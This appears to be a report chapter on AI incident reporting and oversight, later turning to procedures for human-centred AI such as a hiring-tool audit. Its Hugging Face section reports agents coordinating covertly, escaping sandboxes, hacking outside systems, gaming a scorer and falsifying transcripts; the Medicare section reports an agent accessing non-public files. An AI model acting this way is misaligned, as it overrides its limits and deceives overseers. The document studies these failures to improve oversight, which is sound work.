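For example, after a network upgrade, scans go to a folder the software doesn't read, and a radiologist reports that a patient's bleed wasn't flagged. The safety team triages the report by deciding how urgent it is and who should deal with it. Engineers reconstruct events from the logs and find that the scan never reached the software. They trace the problem to the folder and to the screen, which shows no flag both when the software finds no bleed and when it hasn't read the scan. They correct both, because if they repaired only the folder, the next network fault would mislead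 the doctors again. The hospital then publishes the case so that others with the same product can check their own folders.

### How aviation collects near misses

In December 1974 an airliner hit a mountain in Virginia on its approach to Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a crew from another airline had nearly hit the same mountain on the same approach. That airline warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach the crew that crashed.

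The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, started a reporting scheme in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA began to collect the reports instead. Pilots, controllers and mechanics write to NASA about what went wrong. Its analysts remove identifying details, warn the FAA or the industry about urgent hazards, and add the reports to a public database. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, unless it involved an accident or a crime.

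NASA's scheme for reporting aviation incidents works because people gain something by reporting and NASA can't punish them. A rise in reports may mean more near misses or more trust in NASA, so the number of reports doesn't measure how dangerous flying is.

AI companies would find this hard to copy. A pilot usually reports their own mistake, but an engineer who reports a model's misbehaviour may be exposing their employer, and so needs protection from dismissal rather than a waived penalty. California's SB 53, a law on the most advanced models, gives some employees that protection. AI also has no obvious equivalent of NASA. Rao and colleagues cite research that found no central body to receive reports of AI flaws, and one attendee at their workshops did not know where to report a model's behaviour, as opposed to a security hole.

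### What counts as an incident

Several schemes collect reports of AI failures. The AI Incident Database is public, and anyone can contribute to it. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that finds cases in the news. Article 73 of the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 require companies to report certain incidents to the authorities.

| Scheme | What it counts | Who reports | Deadline |
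|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment involving an AI system | Anyone; editors review the submissions | None |
| OECD monitor | Incidents, in which AI led to harm, and hazards, in which it plausibly could | Software that searches news reports | None |
| Article 73 | Death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of EU duties that protect fundamental rights | Providers of high-risk systems | 15 days after learning of the incident; 10 for a death; 2 for infrastructure or a widespread breach |
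| SB 53 | Death or injury from stolen model weights or loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk; or a model that deceives its developer to get round controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, and so materially raises catastrophic risk | Developers of the most advanced models | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |

The two laws mostly require reports only after harm has occurred. The deception clause in SB 53 is an exception, but neither law covers the ordinary near misses that make up much of aviation's database. Article 73 helps investigators by requiring a provider to tell the authorities before changing the system in a way that could affect the search for causes. It applies only to high-risk systems, and the main duties for those systems have not yet taken effect.

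Rao and colleagues quote a paper that found that each incident database uses its own criteria, and an attendee's complaint that incidents are "so dependent on news coverage". These are reported opinions, not measurements by NIST, but they are good reasons to distrust a graph of AI incidents over time. The count can rise because journalists become more interested or because editors widen a definition.

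The monitor's entry on a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data, shows the limits of relying on news. The entry, *Autonomous AI Agent Breaches Hugging Face Infrastructure* (OECD, 2026), is dated 20 July, four days after Hugging Face announced the break-in. Its AI-generated summary attributes the break-in to an autonomous agent but doesn't name the agent's owner. OpenAI staff had seen warning signs from the company's agents weeks earlier, but no newspaper had reported them.

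### The Hugging Face break-in

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was using a set of tasks called ExploitGym to test how well several models could hack. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. This timeline combines OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the longer technical report that OpenAI published with it, and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

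| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | A team at OpenAI sees an agent using an improvised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert. Staff trace it to an ExploitGym run, and those on call advise that the run need not stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, staff find that agents have taken control of an internal service, and take it offline |
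| 7 July | OpenAI resumes the tests on a rebuilt service |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the break-in without knowing who was behind it |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the break-in affected its data |
| 19 July | Another alert leads OpenAI to start stopping the tests |
| 20 July | The two companies compare evidence, and OpenAI concludes that its agents were probably responsible |
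| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its involvement |
| 26 August | OpenAI and outside investigators publish reports |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs. The response to the June alert was a failure of triage more than of detection. Two weeks before the break-in, responders knew that agents were using an internal service as a message board but let the run continue. In July, staff repaired the weaknesses they had found and erased the messages as a side effect. The leaders of the response did not grasp how much the agents were communicating. They dealt with a security fault but not with the agents' tendency to work together to get round their limits.

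The reconstruction depended on Hugging Face's records. Hugging Face used AI models to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events in hours, a job that would usually have taken days. It first tried commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because the log was full of attack commands. It then switched to a model it could run on its own machines, and it advises others to have one ready before an attack.

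On 20 July OpenAI found Hugging Face passwords and access keys among files its agents had left on an outside account. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them, and its own investigation had found the same account and the name of an OpenAI server. Each company had part of the evidence, so the link became clear only when they compared records.

OpenAI dated its report of no recent serious circumvention by its long-horizon model to the same day. In its first public account of the break-in, OpenAI (2026) explained that it had deliberately left off the safeguards described in that report during the hacking tests. Its monitors of written reasoning were not running on these tests either. The report covered a different use of OpenAI's models from the one that led to the break-in.

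### What outside investigators added

OpenAI invited two researchers from METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, who worked under contract to METR. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their six days of work at OpenAI's premises over three visits. The researchers had about 1,300 transcripts of agents' reasoning and actions, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the board. About 1,200 agents had used the board, and about 700 had joined the attack.

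Wijk and colleagues also concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it, whereas OpenAI had described them in July as trying to steal the answers to their tests. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible as set. OpenAI's analysis supports this, since 93% of the tasks discussed on the board came from a group of 198, out of 898, that none of its models had ever solved. Hiding the answers better would reduce theft, but an agent with an impossible task might still look for another way to cheat, so OpenAI is also training agents to report such tasks or stop.

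The investigators also found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, which is another reason to keep independent logs.

OpenAI set the dates the investigators could study and allowed them to quote only thirty passages of the agents' original reasoning. It could also remove non-public information, but the investigators stated that, except where they noted otherwise, it had removed nothing important to their conclusions. METR accepted no payment, though it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. Wijk and colleagues stand by their findings but admit that worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future influenced some decisions about drafting and redaction.

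The investigation covered the agents' behaviour but not OpenAI's response, so the public has only the company's account of why the run continued in June. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers defied their users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results. METR wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, with permission to run the models and analyse their training data.

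### What changed afterwards

Hugging Face fixed the weaknesses that had let the agents in and improved its alarms, so that a serious alarm now reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week. OpenAI extended its monitoring of models' written reasoning. The monitoring now covers all training and tests that involve tool use by models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved. OpenAI is also writing rules on which warnings staff must pass on, who must respond and who may stop or restart a run.

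The most important change may be that responders to the most severe alerts should now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Pausing is therefore the default when staff are unsure, whereas in June someone needed a reason to stop the run. The rule would have helped then only if OpenAI had graded the June alert as severe.

OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. OpenAI knew what to look for when it made this estimate, so the monitors might do less well against a new kind of misbehaviour. A warning would also have helped only if someone had acted on it, and in June nobody did so adequately.

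### The Medicare breach

The other case began on 18 June (early on 19 June in Australia). An OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending got into non-public files on a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. According to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said an investigation would examine why government systems had failed to detect the intrusion.

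Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* takes the later dates from emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament. OpenAI had recorded the breach internally by 12 August, after searching billions of past training and test runs. It emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for the website, on 10 September. Staff noticed the message almost 36 hours later, and nine days passed before the prime minister's office heard about it. Albanese announced the breach in New York on 23 September.

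OpenAI took up to 55 days to find the breach and another 29 to report it. It explained the second delay by saying it was "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Checking helps avoid false alarms, which waste the recipient's time, but OpenAI could have sent Services Australia a preliminary warning first. In July, it had contacted Hugging Face on the day it found the stolen credentials.

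OpenAI's choice of recipient caused further delay. It called the matter a "security vulnerability" and wrote to an inbox for tip-offs from the public. In Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*, a minister admits that staff checked this inbox only once a day and that it attracted hoaxes. The agency told the Australian Cyber Security Centre five days after the email, a delay that a direct call to the centre might have avoided.

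The tabled documents also added to the public account. In its statement to the press, OpenAI mentioned health statistics and internal file names. In its email to the agency, OpenAI reported that the agent had also read parts of internal program files and settings, and had created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records or personal information.

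A 15-day deadline starting on 12 August would have expired on 27 August, two weeks before OpenAI wrote. However, Article 73 would probably not have covered a research agent of this kind, and SB 53 would have been hard to apply when nobody was hurt. A deadline that starts at discovery also would not shorten the first 55 days. That depends on monitoring agents while they work.

Australia set up a taskforce to review how agencies handle such incidents, and its findings will inform planned AI legislation. Tom's Hardware reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, accepted that the company's protocols "were not up to scratch". On 16 September OpenAI published a framework for reporting its models' misbehaviour, with six cases that did not include the Medicare breach. Under the framework, OpenAI reports cases that affect other organisations more slowly for security reasons, but gives a first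 notice as soon as possible. Delaying publication can protect a website that is still vulnerable, but its owner needs to know immediately.

### Who can look inside, and who pays

Since both accounts depended heavily on what OpenAI chose to release, it matters who else can examine a company's records.

| Check | What it can see | Who pays | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal review board | Whatever staff bring to it, including trade secrets | The company | Staff may not pass on a warning |
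| External auditor | Records, systems and staff within an agreed scope | Usually the company under audit | The auditor wants to keep the client |
| Insurer | Information from applicants, inspections, and claims from many clients | Policyholders, through premiums | There is little data on rare disasters |
| Embedded evaluator | Daily work and internal records, as far as the agreement allows | The company, a donor or a regulator | The evaluator may adopt the company's outlook |

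Hospital staff commonly hold regular meetings, often monthly, to review failures and near misses. OpenAI has an internal Safety Advisory Group and a safety committee on the board of its foundation. Such groups depend on the information that reaches them, and in early July the leaders of OpenAI's incident response did not understand what the message board meant. A review board could partly guard against this by asking for a sample of the alerts staff dismissed, as well as the ones they thought serious.

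An external auditor can examine that sample without working under anyone at the company. But auditors need a standard to judge the company against, and AI auditors have had much less time than accountants to agree on one. The terms on which an outside firm is hired also matter. OpenAI hired the security company CrowdStrike to help its lawyers and validate its findings, which is useful technical work but not an audit for the public.

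An insurer loses money if a client's AI system causes harm that the policy covers. It can therefore refuse to cover a hospital, or charge it more, unless the hospital keeps logs and tests its fallback procedures, much as fire insurers require sprinklers. It also sees claims from many clients, so it may spot a product fault that each hospital takes for a local accident. Insurance works best for frequent, moderate losses. If a type of disaster has never happened, an insurer can't estimate its likelihood from past claims and may exclude it from the policy.

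Embedded evaluators work inside a company for long enough to see decisions as people make them. An embedded evaluator could have asked in June why the run was continuing, whereas METR arrived after the break-in. In September 2026 the Indian news agency ANI reported that Anthropic had committed to embedded outside evaluators and that OpenAI had pledged to do the same.

American aviation shows the danger of having inspectors on the payroll of the company they inspect. Boeing employees do some of the work of certifying its aircraft on the FAA's behalf. In its 2020 report on the 737 MAX, the US House transportation committee cited an internal Boeing survey in which 39% of those who replied had felt undue pressure. America's nuclear regulator instead stations its own inspectors at power plants. Plant operators pay for much of the regulator's work through fees, but they can't choose or dismiss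 the inspectors.

### Do safety culture and audits reduce harm?

The best evidence comes from outside AI. In *An Intervention to Decrease Catheter-Related Bloodstream Infections in the ICU* (2006), Pronovost, Needham and colleagues studied intensive care units in Michigan that combined a programme to improve safety culture with a short list of precautions. Staff could stop a colleague who skipped a step, except in an emergency. The average infection rate fell from 7.7 to 1.4 per 1,000 days of catheter use within 18 months. The study had no control group, and nobody can tell how much the culture programme contributed.

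*Matching Michigan* (Bion, Richardson and colleagues, 2013) evaluated a similar programme in England. Infections in adult units fell by about 60%, but the fall did not speed up after staff received the training. The researchers thought the fall was probably part of a wider improvement in English hospitals. A company that adopts a safety programme and then has fewer incidents could wrongly credit the programme.

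Medical audit, in which someone measures doctors' work against a standard and gives them the results, has a modest average effect. Ivers, Jamtvedt and colleagues pooled randomised trials in *Audit and feedback* (2012) and found that doctors followed the recommended practice 4.3 percentage points more often in the median comparison. Feedback worked better when performance had been poor to begin with, and when the feedback was repeated, came from a supervisor or colleague, and included targets and a plan.

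Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat normally chose and paid the firms that audited their pollution, which created a conflict of interest. In an experiment, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues took a random group of factories, had their auditors assigned at random and paid from a central fund, and sent other people to recheck some of the readings. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) reports that these auditors were about 80% less likely to pass a factory that broke the limit, and that the factories reduced their pollution. AI is harder to audit than factory pollution because there is often no agreed reading to repeat. But the conflict of interest is the same, and assigning auditors independently would be a sensible way to reduce it.

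### Can commitments survive competition?

A company with a review board and a reporting scheme can still discourage reports that would delay a launch. Sceptics expect a company's commitment to safety to fade when a rival is about to release something better. Rao and colleagues list competitive pressure among the barriers to monitoring, along with administrative work and the low priority companies give to sharing information. The House committee found that competition with Airbus had put Boeing under pressure to cut costs and keep the 737 MAX on schedule.

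OpenAI's conduct only partly supports the sceptics. It resumed its hacking tests two days after finding that agents had taken over an internal service, though nothing in its reports shows that competition was the reason. After the break-in, it paused some training of its latest models and still had its largest planned training run on hold in late August, which it said came at significant cost. So a company will sometimes accept delay, but the warnings in May and June were not enough to make OpenAI do so until there was a public incident.

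A company is more likely to keep a burdensome commitment if its rivals have to keep it too. The Associated Press and Forbes reported that on 29 September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with the White House that provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, so a company that falls behind could drop the audit just when outsiders most need one. Illinois's SB 315 instead makes outside audits a legal duty for developers of the most advanced models. Legislation can stop companies from opting out, but the Gujarat experiment suggests that it should also stop them from choosing their own auditors.

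## The criticism that principles lack procedures

A law can make a company hire an independent auditor, but the auditor needs something definite to check. Suppose an employer uses AI to score recorded job interviews and has promised to keep people in control of hiring. The auditor finds that a manager opens every score, spends about ten seconds on it and has never overruled one. The auditor cannot tell from the employer's promise whether this is good enough.

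Critics of human-centred AI complain that the field has produced plenty of principles and hardly any procedures. A principle, such as "keep people in control", states a goal. Designers and managers also need a procedure, which is a sequence of steps that sets out who does what and when, what test they apply, and what happens after each result.

The wording of the principles supports the complaint. Xu, Gao and Dainoff's *An HCAI Methodological Framework (HCAI-MF)* (2023) lists eight principles, including that people should be able to control an AI system's behaviour "when necessary". Pyae's *What is Human-Centeredness in Human-Centered AI?* (2025) defines human control as the authority to oversee, intervene in and direct a system "as needed". Calvano and colleagues, who derived four principles from 58 papers about the EU's AI Act, call for "appropriate" transparency so that people can take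 control. Designers who read any of these still have to work out the hard part, which is when control is necessary and who judges that.

### What medicine has and AI lacks

The best-known version of the argument is Brent Mittelstadt's *Principles Alone Cannot Guarantee Ethical AI* (2019). Mittelstadt, a philosopher at Oxford, observed that AI ethics had largely settled on principles like those of medical ethics. Doctors can work with such broad principles because they share an aim, the patient's health, and owe the patient a duty of care. Their profession also has a long record of what counts as good conduct and tested ways of applying its principles to cases, and a doctor who ignores them can lose the right to practise. Mittelstadt argued that AI developers have little of this. An engineer who builds a system that scores job interviews works for the company that sells it and owes the applicants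 no comparable duty.

In their review *From What to How*, Morley, Floridi and colleagues (2020) sorted the available tools for ethical AI by principle and by stage of development. They found that the tools were concentrated on explaining what a model does. Few tools addressed other principles, and many were hard to use without help. In their handbook chapter *Human-Centered Design of Artificial Intelligence*, Margetis and colleagues (2021) similarly criticise design guidelines for describing goals without defining how to reach them.

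Better procedures would answer Morley's and Margetis's criticisms, but only part of Mittelstadt's. An engineer could follow excellent instructions and still have no duty to the applicants and hold no licence that could be revoked.

Shneiderman conceded some of this in advance. In his February 2020 paper, he named several practices for managing safety but wrote that discussing them further was "beyond this paper" and that independent oversight needed "much deeper discussions". Later that year he published his fifteen recommendations for teams, organisations and the industry. These partly answer the criticism because they assign responsibilities to each group, but they mostly lack procedures for carrying them out. A company that sets up an internal review board, for example, must still decide how often the board meets, which cases it sees and whether it can stop a release.

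His examples of devices are closer to procedures than his recommendations are. For example, a pain-relief pump locks for six to ten minutes after each dose, following a rule with a clear test and consequence that nobody needs to interpret. So the criticism applies less to his engineering than to his advice on what people in an organisation should do.

### What developers do with principles

In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) tested whether a statement of principles changes what developers decide. They gave 11 short scenarios to 63 students and 105 professional developers, and told some participants to consider the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society. These participants' answers did not differ detectably from those of a control group.

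The scenarios were imaginary and the participants had only just been shown the code, so the experiment provides little evidence about a code that people study for years or can lose their jobs for breaking. It does suggest that handing developers a list and asking them to bear it in mind achieves very little.

For *Human-Centered AI Design in Reality* (2022), Hartikainen, Väänänen and colleagues interviewed 12 practitioners in Finland, each from a different company, about the early stages of AI projects. Eight said they had no established process. One described having "just enough so that it would not be chaos". In ten companies, the AI team worked separately from the user experience designers, who typically joined once the model was running to add an interface.

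Eleven of the 12 practitioners said that users' needs were the basis of the design, but 11 of the companies left users out of early testing. Half learned about users by talking to the paying client, and three talked about the client when the interviewers asked about the user. One saw no point in asking people what kind of chatbot they wanted before knowing whether it was technically possible. None mentioned checking training data from outside sources for bias.

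These practitioners seem to have accepted the main principle of human-centred design without assigning anyone to carry it out. The client for an interview scorer would be the employer, so a developer who consulted only the client would never hear from an applicant. This is close to Mittelstadt's point about whom developers serve.

The figures probably overstate how disorganised the industry is. Hartikainen and colleagues chose mainly small and medium-sized companies whose teams could shape their own way of working, so they were likely to find few fixed processes. They also did the interviews before companies began building products on large language models.

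Even a company with an orderly process can have trouble assigning the work. Subramonyam, Im and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Guidelines in Practice*, analysed 280 industry guidelines and interviewed 21 professionals in 14 organisations. In ordinary software projects, designers specify what the user will see and engineers build it, so a designer can specify a to-do list without knowing much about the code. If the list has to create tasks from the user's emails, someone must also choose representative emails, decide what counts as a task, and plan for the model's mistakes. Engineers usually control the data and the model, but these decisions depend on what users want.

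Designers may not be able to follow a guideline that tells them to handle errors well. Subramonyam and colleagues found that projects rarely began with users' needs, because designers struggled to define an AI feature before they knew what the model could do. In successful teams, designers and engineers delayed committing to a solution and shared unfinished technical details that they would normally have kept to themselves. They had invented these habits as they went along, and the study recorded them without measuring whether users got better products.

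Guidelines are useful, though not always in the ways intended. For *Investigating How Practitioners Use Human-AI Guidelines*, a study of Google's People + AI Guidebook, Yildirim and colleagues (2023) interviewed 31 practitioners. The practitioners used the guidebook to solve design problems, but also to teach themselves about AI, explain it to colleagues in other departments, and write their own company's guidance. They wanted more help at the start of a project, when choosing a problem suited to AI. Xu and colleagues cite this study as evidence that guidelines are too abstract, but that is only part of what it found. Guidelines too vague to follow step by step can still give designers and engineers a common vocabulary.

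Surveys of what practitioners consider important are less informative. Pyae collected 81 definitions of human-centred AI, reduced them to 26 attributes with the help of 15 experts, and had 120 practitioners rate each attribute from 1 to 7. Every average fell between 4.82 and 5.91. "Human values" ranked first, and "human control" ranked 13th with an average of 5.38.

The ratings for control varied more than those for any other attribute except "human emotions", so practitioners disagree about it more than its fairly high average suggests. Pyae sorts the attributes into four tiers and puts control a tier above human well-being, but their average ratings differ by only 0.04 points, which could easily be chance in a sample of this size. The practitioners also didn't have to make any trade-offs when rating. A manager who rates human control at 7 might rate it lower after learning that it takes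 50 hours a month.

### A framework that stops before the measurements

Xu and colleagues wrote their paper to fill the gap between principles and practice. Their framework has five parts.

| Part | What it offers a project team |
|---|---|
| Requirement hierarchy | Four levels, from design goals through principles and guidelines down to specific, measurable requirements for the product |
| Methods | A catalogue of approaches, such as user experience design and ethical governance, with activities for each |
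| Process | Activities for every stage, from defining the problem to monitoring the system after release |
| Collaboration | Advice for mixed teams, such as agreeing on shared goals and on how to make decisions |
| Design paradigms | Three scales to think on: one person with one AI system, a network of people and systems, and the society around them |

Many of the activities in the process are themselves principles. For example, "Mitigate data bias" appears at the data stage of ethical governance, with no indication of who should measure the bias, how, or how much of it is acceptable. The requirement hierarchy is more promising, because completing it would require a team to connect each principle to something measurable.

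The paper's example doesn't reach measurable requirements. It is about cars that drive themselves some of the time and need a driver who can take over. Xu and colleagues reviewed the literature, listed the shortcomings of current designs and drew up requirements. The driver should be able to accept, reject or override the car's suggestions. The car should monitor the driver's state and, in an emergency, take over temporarily if the driver is unresponsive. They call these high-level requirements, which in their own hierarchy are guidelines, one level above measurable requirements.

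An engineer can't build the emergency function without knowing what "unresponsive" means. It might mean that the driver has not touched the wheel or looked at the road for four seconds after an alarm. That may be too long, since a car at 110 kilometres per hour covers about 120 metres in four seconds, but a much shorter limit would let the car take over from someone checking a mirror. The engineer also has to know whether the car should then brake in its lane or pull over. Making these choices is most of the work, and it requires experiments with drivers.

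Xu and colleagues did not build or test a car for the paper. They call their framework conceptual and ask for case studies in real settings. They also list obstacles that companies may meet and suggest a remedy for each. If a company has difficulty putting principles into practice, they suggest translating the principles into actionable guidelines, writing checklists and building them into the workflow, but a company with this difficulty doesn't know how to do that.

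The best defence of the principles is that human-centred design also lacked methods in the 1980s and acquired them through practice. That seems fair, and it suggests that the framework now needs to be tried out in projects more than it needs new parts.

### A template for oversight

The template of Gaube and colleagues is a narrower and more detailed form, which would be a procedure if completed thoroughly. An organisation uses it to describe the task, the AI system and the people involved, and then to set out how real-time, systemic and compliance overseers will each monitor the system, assess risks, decide and intervene. This includes what signals the overseers receive, how often they check them, what rules guide their decisions and what they write down.

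Teams of the paper's authors completed it for four uses: hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, software transcribes recorded interviews, and a model trained on 1,000 earlier applicants scores each new applicant from 0 to 100. Poor sound makes the transcripts less accurate, especially if the applicant's first language is not English, and the errors can lower the score. A hiring manager receives warnings about poor recordings and may ignore the score, a technician compares scores across groups, and compliance officers judge whether a reported problem is unfair.

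The form is useful up to this point because it connects a particular harm to particular people and signals. But under decisions, it tells all the overseers to rely on their training, their duties and "their own discretion". It doesn't say how bad a transcript must be before the manager has to ignore the score, or how large a gap between groups must be before the technician has to stop the software. The paper says that documenting "decision thresholds" for this case helped expose a risk of confused responsibility, yet the completed form contains no thresholds.

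It also has the manager check each applicant's word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words the applicant said. Calculating this requires a correct transcript, which nobody has for a new applicant. Either the software has to estimate its own errors, perhaps least reliably for the accents it handles worst, or somebody has to transcribe the applicant's speech by hand.

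Discretion is easier to defend in air traffic control. Software predicts traffic 20 to 30 minutes ahead and suggests ways to avoid conflicts, and controllers may override or ignore its suggestions at once because there is no time to wait for a committee to decide. Controllers train for years, and regulations already fix how close two aircraft may come. A hiring manager has no equivalent of that minimum distance, so leaving the decision to override to the manager's discretion creates a much larger gap in the procedure.

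Gaube and colleagues report that completing the form encouraged structured reflection, clarified responsibilities and revealed risks that people might have overlooked. These are the impressions of people who helped design the form. They did not measure whether organisations using it catch more errors or harm fewer people.

### Management and design standards

Standards bodies have written procedures too, and outside inspectors can check whether a company follows some of them. ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 standard for managing AI work, requires an organisation to adopt a policy, assign responsibilities, assess risks and effects on people, audit itself, and correct the problems it finds. The organisation chooses from a list of controls and must justify any it leaves out. An outside body can then certify the organisation.

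The certificate covers the management system, not any product. An employer could hold regular risk meetings, keep full minutes, and still use a scorer that marks applicants down for their accents, if it had assessed the risk and decided to accept it. The standard requires the employer to set criteria for acceptable risk but lets it choose the level.

Under IEEE 7000, a 2021 design standard, a team describes how people will use the planned system, asks those it may affect what they value, and ranks the answers. The team then turns these values into requirements, each of which can be traced back to the value behind it. If applicants said they wanted a fair hearing, for example, the team might require that anyone can ask for a person to mark their interview. This step is missing from the driving example, and it would bring in the people whom most of the Finnish developers left out. The standard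 can't guarantee that a team will rank the applicants' values above the client's deadline.

European standards bodies are also drafting a standard on oversight, logging and transparency to support the AI Act. This one will probably matter most to companies, because if the EU recognises it, a company that follows it will be presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements. Article 14 requires that overseers be able to understand a system and stop it, "as appropriate and proportionate". The standard could specify tests for this, or it could restate the requirement at greater length without making it more specific.

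No published study seems to compare the harm done by similar AI systems with and without any of these standards. ISO/IEC 42001 is too new to have a long record, and companies that volunteer for certification are probably already more careful than others, so a simple comparison would overstate its benefit.

### A full procedure for a hiring tool

The interview scorer shows how much a principle leaves undecided. Suppose an employer has 1,000 applicants a month and invites 100 of them to meet in person. The steps and numbers below illustrate what "keep people in control" could mean for this employer.

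| Step | Who and when | Test | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Check the recording | An assistant, before anyone uses the score | The assistant types out 100 words from each interview with poor sound, and from 50 others picked at random. Does the software's transcript contain more than 15 errors? | If so, the assistant deletes the score and a manager marks the interview |
| 2. Mark without the score | A hiring manager, within five working days | The manager marks the 150 interviews closest to the cut-off and 50 random rejections against written criteria. Do mark and score agree on whether to invite? | If not, a second manager, who has seen neither, decides |
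| 3. Compare groups | An analyst, on the first working day of the month | Is any group's invitation rate below 80% of the highest group's? | If so, two managers mark 50 rejected interviews from each of the two groups without seeing the scores |
| 4. Suspend | The analyst or a named deputy, the same day | Did the managers pass at least five more from the lower group, or has its rate over three months stayed below 80%? | If so, the analyst turns off the scores, tells every manager, and has people mark all interviews rejected since the last clean check |
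| 5. Carry on without the tool | The head of recruitment, from that day | Can managers mark every new interview before the deadline? | If not, the head of recruitment brings in trained staff from elsewhere or extends the deadline |
| 6. Restart | A compliance officer, after the repair | On 200 old interviews that people have marked, does the tool pass the 80% test and agree with managers as often as they agree with each other? | If so, the officer signs and the tool restarts; otherwise it stays off |
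| 7. Hear appeals | A manager new to the case, within ten working days of a request | Does the applicant pass when the manager marks the interview without the score? | If so, the employer invites the applicant and the manager reports the error to the analyst |

The second step keeps managers from copying the software, since they commit to their own marks before they see its answer. At 15 minutes each, 200 interviews take 50 hours a month. Marking all 1,000 would take 250 hours, so this step alone uses up a fifth of the time the tool was supposed to save. An employer who finds that too expensive can reduce the sample, but then has to admit that it has less control.

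The 80% test, also called the four-fifths rule, comes from American guidelines on employee selection. Suppose that in one month 86 of the 800 applicants whose first language is English receive invitations, and 14 of the other 200 do. The rates are 10.75% and 7%, so the second is 65% of the first. If the tool treated both groups alike, a gap at least this large would still appear by chance about one month in nine. If the analyst turned off the tool after every such gap, many of the shutdowns would be false alarms, so the analyst first has people mark a sample. If the same rates continued for three months, chance would produce such a gap less than once in 100 times.

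An employer could reasonably choose other numbers, such as 10 transcript errors instead of 15, or set a stricter test for groups. Once the numbers are in writing, an auditor can ask for March's comparison, see that the figure was 65%, and look for the 100 interviews that managers should have marked. Applicants and unions can also argue for a different number, which they can't do with a promise to keep people in control. The analyst has authority to stop the tool without waiting for the head of recruitment, who may be reluctant to stop it while there are vacancies to fill.

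A hazard analysis such as STPA would help find harms that these steps don't cover, and the employer would then need further steps to address them. The obvious gap is bias that the managers share with the software. If the managers also prefer certain accents, their marks will agree with the scores and the software will pass every test. The procedure also doesn't establish that high scorers do the job better, because the employer never sees the people it rejects at work. The employer could reserve five of the 100 invitations for randomly chosen applicants below the cut-off and follow up those it hires, though learning much from so few would take years.

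The employer could test the procedure by using it for a randomly chosen half of its vacancies and keeping its old practice for the rest. A panel that didn't know which method had been used could then mark a sample of rejected interviews from both halves and count the applicants who should have got through. This would provide evidence about outcomes, which both the framework and the template lack.

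### When a procedure becomes box-ticking

People who distrust procedures reply that an organisation can carry out every step without controlling anything. Gaube and colleagues share this worry and expect regulators to have trouble turning legal requirements into testable criteria.

The hiring tool's 80% test is easy to pass without treating anyone better. In the example, inviting three more of the 200 applicants and three fewer of the 800 would raise the ratio from 65% to 82%. A manager who wanted to avoid trouble could invite those three and then reject them in person, so the analyst would need to compare job offers as well as invitations.

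Since July 2023, New York City has enforced a law requiring employers who rely on automated hiring tools to get a yearly bias audit from an independent auditor and publish a summary. The audit includes the same kind of ratio between groups, but the law doesn't specify how employers must respond to the result or set a ratio at which they must stop using the tool.

Few employers seem to have made this measurement. In *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), student investigators checked the websites of 391 employers and found audit reports from 18. The others did not necessarily break the law, because the duty applies only if the tool substantially assists or replaces a person's decision, and employers largely judge for themselves whether theirs does. An employer may therefore avoid the audit by saying that a human is in control because a manager always makes the final decision.

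Medicine, Mittelstadt's example of a field with tested methods, has had mixed results with one of its simplest procedures, the surgical checklist. Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009) introduced a checklist in eight hospitals around the world, and deaths after surgery fell from 1.5% to 0.8%. Hospitals across Ontario later adopted such checklists under official pressure. Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014) found that the death rate barely changed across 101 of them, from 0.71% to 0.65%, although the hospitals reported using the checklists almost every time. Neither study assigned hospitals at random, and Ontario had less room to improve because its death rate was already lower. The results probably differed partly because the eight hospitals had volunteered and their teams trained colleagues, while many Ontario hospitals treated the checklist as a form to complete.

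This is a reason to measure what a procedure achieves rather than go back to principles. An employer with only a principle leaves no comparable records, while one who follows the seven steps mechanically will at least leave records that reveal it, for example by showing that a manager marked 200 interviews in an afternoon.

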